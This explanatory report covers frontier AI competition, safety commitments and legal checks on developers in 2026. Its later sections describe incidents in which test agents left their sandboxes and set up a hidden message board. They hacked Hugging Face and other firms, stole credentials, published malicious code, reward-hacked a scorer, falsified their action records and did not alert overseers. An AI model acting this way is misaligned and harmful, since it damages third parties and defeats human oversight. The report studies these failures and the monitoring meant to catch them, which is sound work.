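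Competition gives developers a further reason to withhold bad news. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders repair the software, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses the episode to introduce a model of this dilemma, but notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

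In the model, a developer finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A rival sees the warning, infers that the developer may be far ahead, and decides whether to speed up. Suppose 60% of developers who find such evidence are far ahead, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the developer is far ahead. Publishing a warning adds 1 to the developer's payoff. If the rival speeds up, that subtracts 2 from the payoff of a developer that is far ahead and 1 from that of any other developer. Preparing the warning subtracts anywhere from 0 to 5.

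In the solution, the developers with the most advanced models publish 10% of their dangerous findings, and other developers publish 15%. The leaders, whose findings matter most, are therefore the most likely to withhold them. The rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. If it sped up after every warning, leaders would stop publishing, and a warning would no longer suggest that its publisher was ahead, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

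Rewarding warnings also makes the rival speed up more often. If a warning becomes twice as valuable to the developer, twice as many appear, and each is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival does so four times as often. Compulsory publication would also lead the rival to speed up in this example. The rival would know that leaders were no longer holding back, would put the chance that the developer is ahead at 60%, and would speed up every time. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if the developer's only motive is to prevent a shared accident, though large outside rewards can reverse this. These results are theoretical, and outsiders can't easily count the warnings a company decided not to give.

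### Has competition reduced safety effort?

A direct test would compare how much safety work the same developers do under strong and weak competition. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct, consisting mostly of policy changes, companies' explanations for them, the views of staff, and a laboratory game.

Developers have weakened many of their written commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. These are the documents in which developers state how they will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. In their own accounts of the changes, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, as the concealment argument would predict.

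The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, improvements slightly outnumber weakenings. Language models did most of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study doesn't test why the companies changed their policies or whether their practice changed too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports, for example, that xAI committed in February 2025 to having outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and that by August it had weakened that commitment without a clear justification.

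Anthropic is the developer that has most openly linked weakening a safety commitment to competition. Its earlier policy required it to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on its rivals. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

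This is good evidence that competition can change what a company promises, but weaker evidence that it has reduced safety work, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company also blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security measures that no company could achieve alone. Like any company that relaxes a promise, it has an obvious interest in blaming its circumstances.

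Competition has also pushed companies toward caution, so it is not simply a race to the bottom. Anthropic says its first policy, from 2023, started a "race to the top", because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

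Staff at the leading developers are worried enough that more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Because the signatories chose themselves, the number is weak evidence of typical opinion, and it doesn't show whether their employers had cut any tests.

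Several company leaders have also asked for binding limits, and two explanations fit their requests. One, based on the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is that a common rule frees each company from the pressure to keep up. The other is less flattering and comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

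In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a simulated AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who got furthest won a prize. But each unsafe choice increased a player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

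Neither of the experiment's two preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risk when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risk when competing than when working alone. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident would harm people who had no part in the race.

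## What checks on AI developers exist in 2026?

Competition encourages developers to take risks, but a check can counteract this if the people who run it learn of a danger in time and have the power to act. By December 2026, developers faced more checks than in January 2025, when Eurasia Group warned that restraints would erode. Most of the new checks require companies to disclose information, and hardly any would let an outsider stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

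### Inside the companies

A developer's executives and directors have the best information and the most power, since they can read every test result and halt a training run the same day. Anthropic's leaders used this power when they delayed training their next model in late 2026. But few outsiders can make a developer's leaders use it, and companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves.

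Employees often learn about a danger before anyone outside does, but they cannot block a release. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their employers' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Executives don't have to act on employees' warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

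Staff have more influence if they can take their evidence to someone with legal powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool that lets people who work with AI providers report suspected violations to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

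Investors could also be a check, since they can refuse to fund a company they consider reckless. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such a warning helps protect a company against shareholders who might later complain that it misled them, but it doesn't protect people who own no shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought public shareholders would make caution harder.

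### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Third-party evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI allowed the evaluator METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR could publish what it found, but it had no legal power to demand access or order fixes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that California law requires developers to report whether they used outside evaluators when they release a model, but this rule doesn't require them to use any.

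The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the EU's AI Office and its external evaluators struggled to examine some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before the office gained the power to require access.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

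1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that tests whether these controls work and whether colleagues fix the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company repairs what they identify.

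The internal controls are safeguards. The testing team, the auditor and the board committee are checks because they bring in people from outside the development team. For example, a development team that runs three versions of a safety test would find it harder to rely on the most reassuring one if an auditor asked to see all three.

However, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for a board that ignores the auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Some frontier developers haven't signed, including Microsoft and the Chinese companies that release some of the strongest open-weight models.

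The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". The text mentions that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, a reference Basu calls vague.

### What American states require

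SB 53 requires developers to do some of what they used to do voluntarily. Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, a developer must publish the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and the results of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are normally due every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

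The duty to report on internal use matters because a company may run its strongest model on its own computers long before customers see it, and an agent can escape during that time. However, the office receives only the company's summary of its own assessment, not the underlying test results.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three kinds of incident, and Wharton adds a fourth:

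- someone gains access to a model's trained parameters without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deliberately evades safeguards.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no containment failure so far has clearly met the Californian definition. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, copies confidential files from three other companies and uses them to score better on a test before engineers shut it down. Nobody is hurt, and the companies lose nothing they can't replace. Only one of the four kinds of incident, deliberate evasion of safeguards, could apply, and the developer might argue that the agent was looking for answers and not trying to evade anything.

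The legislature narrowed the definition on purpose. According to the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares a small office from reading about trivial faults, but it also excludes near misses that could warn officials before anyone gets hurt. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law left out OpenAI's hack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

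California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to qualify. If ignoring a rule saves a company $50 million, a $1 million penalty won't change its decision, even if the state catches every offender. The attorney general would have to find dozens of separate violations to outweigh that saving. Bad publicity may deter a company more, but the public will learn little from most incident reports, because the state exempts them from public records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

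Companies largely write the standard that the state enforces. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise in the framework can violate the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and didn't do so for its newest models. Because the law punishes only broken promises, it could encourage developers to keep removing or weakening commitments in later versions of their frameworks.

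New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting period to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. The states would therefore learn sooner about an agent that injured someone, but they might still not learn about the weekend agent that only copied files.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three laws, groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws have no federal equivalent, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a containment failure.

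### The European Union's stronger powers

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Article 55 of its AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to secure those models, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission includes loss of control among those risks.

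The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate a model directly, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market.

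The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, this comes to €300 million. If a violation saved the company €50 million, and the AI Office caught one offender in four and imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €75 million, enough to make the violation unprofitable. California's penalty would be far too small to make the same violation unprofitable.

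The office used its first power quickly. At the end of August it reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they prevent models from taking unsanctioned actions and what they do when a model breaches containment (Mondaq, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the office's scientific panel that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

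These questions have not yet led to findings, but four months without a fine is weak evidence that the office is timid. Christoph compares this with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect. It imposed no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take the rules more seriously.

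#### Does the law apply before release?

The most serious doubt is whether the AI Act applies when agents escape during testing, as some have. The act exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that phase. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office won't police testing as such, but that the act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the European market.

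The official's reading makes practical sense, since a company can hardly expect an exemption for tests to cover damage to someone else's servers. But even under this reading, the office can act only after a model has escaped. If Scannell is right, the strongest law in force doesn't apply to a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the breach at Hugging Face.

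#### What counts as a serious incident?

European law has a harm threshold of its own. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition of a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
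- serious harm to property or the environment.

The weekend agent again seems to fall outside the definition. Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the breach at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

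Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. Neither deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm.

A reporting duty also works only if the developer notices the incident. The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the scientific panel raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

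#### Who does the work?

The AI Office has few staff for such broad powers. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the powers took effect, or nine for each of the four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports a slightly higher official figure of more than 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

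A single official can demand documents from a company, such as a description of its sandboxes, but it takes experienced engineers to judge whether the answers are complete. The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel help with this, and the European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. But most of the experts also have university jobs, and their advice cannot replace permanent inspectors.

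The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Those rules cover uses such as critical infrastructure, where a system could hurt people without escaping human control. The delay therefore affects the risk of ordinary accidents more than the risk of containment failures.

### General law

Older laws that weren't written with AI in mind can still apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents in October.

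The FTC can ask about an incident that injured nobody, which makes its demands broader than the reporting duties in SB 53. It could also, in principle, treat a broken safety promise as deception, which might give the White House accord more legal weight than its signatories intended. But the agency's job is to protect consumers, and a company that openly admits to running dangerous experiments may not be deceiving anyone.

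Criminal law is poorly suited to autonomous agents. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, a prosecutor must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. If an engineer tells an agent to get the best possible score on a test, and the agent breaks into a rival's server to steal the answers, the engineer did not intend the break-in. A court cannot convict the agent either, because it is not a person. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others.

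In San Francisco, a legal nonprofit is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which it says broke the state's law against computer crime. OpenAI rejects the claim as baseless.

The outcome affects whether the threat of liability makes companies careful. OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu, so bankruptcy would hardly limit what its owners could lose in a $100 billion accident. The main obstacle to making the company pay would be proving that it is legally responsible.

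### Across borders

Governments have no common authority over AI developers. The summits that Britain started in 2023 have produced declarations and voluntary commitments, but no inspectors. Government institutes that study advanced AI cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Christoph describes its work as developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. Shared methods could spare developers from incompatible tests and make it harder for them to seek out an easy one, but they don't oblige any developer to be tested.

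As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, 29 countries joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which The Next Web describes as notably light on specifics.

Agreement between the United States and China would matter most. The Next Web reported in the summer that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington in September, with AI on the agenda. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

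Open-weight models make the lack of coordination worse. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and developers ranked it above leading American models on a coding leaderboard. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw such a model from sale in Europe, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

### More checks than in January 2025, or fewer?

| Check | Who can act | What they can see | Strongest power | Use by December 2026 |
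|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Executives, boards | Everything the company knows | Stop training or release | Anthropic delayed training |
| Staff | Employees | Internal evidence | Object, resign, report | Internal warnings |
| Outside evaluators | METR and others | What the company shares | Publish findings | Inquiry into an OpenAI incident |
| White House accord | Auditors, board committees | Internal controls | None in law | Signed in September |
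| California's SB 53 | Emergency office, attorney general | Public reports, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation | A watchdog alleges a violation |
| New York and Illinois laws | State authorities | Incident reports within 72 hours | None before 2027 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Documents, models, source code | Fines of 3% of turnover, market withdrawal | Requests for information |
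| General American law | FTC, courts | Documents they demand | Court orders, damages | Inquiry and lawsuit under way |
| International bodies | Governments | Shared research | None | Work on common test methods |

Checks on AI developers have increased overall since January 2025, when no American state had a law written for frontier developers. California's law is now in force, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The office has begun to demand documents.

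However, the claim is right about the American federal government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and twenty months later he signed an accord with no penalties. Most frontier developers are American, so the federal government has the most direct authority over them, but it still relies mainly on their promises.

Outsiders have gained more information about AI developers than power over them. VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that Amodei's September call for oversight had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement". This is fair about penalties but too harsh on the AI Office, which can threaten a large fine when it makes a request. Only the AI Office can order a frontier model off a major market because of systemic risk, and no law in force clearly authorizes a regulator to halt a training run.

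In 2025, the agents that Bremmer and Kupchan wrote about were new products with little access to other systems. By the summer of 2026, agents had broken into other companies' computers. A reporting law that would have been a reasonable check on a chatbot may be a weak check on an agent that can do damage over a weekend, because the report arrives after the damage. Outsiders can therefore become less able to prevent an accident even as the number of checks grows.

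## What has gone wrong so far, and were weak checks to blame?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had broken into outsiders' computer systems during testing. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which developers switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do without them. Some of the agents had finished or stopped before anyone noticed them. But no published account describes an agent that people could not stop, so these were containment failures, not uncontrollable breakouts.

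The agents got outside their limits in three ways. OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to contain them. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, and in one test of an OpenAI model, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, the testers deliberately gave an agent internet access, and it did things online that they had not authorised.

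| When | Model | How it left its limits | Damage | Who noticed | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Connection left open | Break-ins at third parties | Anthropic, in August | September |
| April or later | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal model (Anthropic) | Connection left open | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
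| May to July | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Got past containment | Break-in at Hugging Face, misuse of other accounts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Before August | An OpenAI model | Connection left open | Break-in at one website | The outside tester | 4 August |
| Before August | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Had access, exceeded instructions | Unauthorised actions online | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |

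### From a missing file to Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't open because its sandbox had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept working at the problem and eventually tried, without success, to get online.

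Four days later another agent was missing a file. It left a note in a shared internal service that supplied agents with software, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and began leaving their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission. The managers who handled the later security alarms did not know about the board or what it meant.

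A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a difficult test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. They found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. On 5 July OpenAI's security team discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The team took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had found a new route to the internet and set up a new board.

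Over the next three days the agents collected login details that people had accidentally left exposed online. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 13 July they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

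Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken two of them. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July, eight weeks after the team had first seen agents online.

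The attack on Hugging Face never raised an alarm at OpenAI. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the company might not have learned about the attack until Hugging Face traced its source.

### Why the agents did it

When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility, it explained the attack as an attempt to steal test answers from Hugging Face's database. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later explained it differently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

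Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

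The behaviour is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents given more time were also more likely to join the board.

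Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the model's training runs.

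Many agents noted in their chain of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem) that hacking a real company was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but ran it when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

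The agents also researched ways to change the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were nearly always meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and the researchers rarely saw an attempt to deceive people. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but false entries could make future investigations less reliable, because they will depend on the same kind of records.

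### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and found three incidents on the second. On 27 July it told the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

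In the most damaging case, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, found the real one and broke in during four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, 15 real computers ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that everything around it was simulated.

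The third model, an internal one, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident because they were collecting records for METR, an outside group, to review. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This was the earliest known incident of the year and took the longest to find. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

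### When the tester is the one who slips

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had reported models going beyond the limits of their tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of accidental cyberattacks by AI, identifies the partners as Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. In Irregular's case, a connection was again open by mistake, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real site, which the model attacked.

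In the institute's own test of Claude Mythos 5, the testers let the model use the internet, and it took a series of actions they had not authorised. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The test did not involve a faulty sandbox, and better isolation would not have helped, because the model already had permission to go online.

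Third-party evaluators are one of the main checks on AI developers, and these incidents happened on their premises. Outside testers need a model's safeguards lowered to measure what it can do, and they may have smaller security teams than the developer. More testing by more organisations would therefore create more places from which an agent could escape, unless testers had to meet the same standards as developers.

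Less is known about Meta. Axios reports only that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the company, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### How much harm did they do?

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private test data to a public page. They edited a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached Hugging Face's live systems. They also misused one customer's application on the cloud service Modal and a handful of accounts on other services. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

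The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents describe no injuries or physical damage, and nothing in them comes near California's threshold for a catastrophe. The incidents are useful as evidence because they show how far agents got before anyone intervened.

The harm stayed small partly because the agents were trying to get a test score, and wrecking servers would not have helped. According to Axios, one agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using its stolen access. The defenders had little to do with that restraint. An agent with the same access and a task that rewarded destruction could have done much more damage over the same weekend.

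### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind the attack, and four days later it found and shut down one more version. The delay shows how hard it can be for a large laboratory to list the copies of a model it is running.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. The breach was one reason. Another was that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, as it had announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

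The company now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alarms, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the test that set off the alarm on 27 June would probably have stopped that day.

Despite these repairs, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company reported this in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

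Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox has no unintended connections, confirm that each task can be solved, and state in the instructions what the model may and may not do (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to monitor each test as it runs and end it if the model goes beyond its limits. Each measure addresses something that went wrong that year. Both companies made these changes without a court or regulator ordering them to.

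### Did weak checks matter?

OpenAI already had tools that could have caught its agents. It monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the standing instructions and software that customers get.

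Both figures probably overstate how well the tools would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight and tested the other safeguards only after the event. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a much cruder monitor might have caught them. OpenAI had left the monitors off these tests, and nobody outside the company was in a position to ask why.

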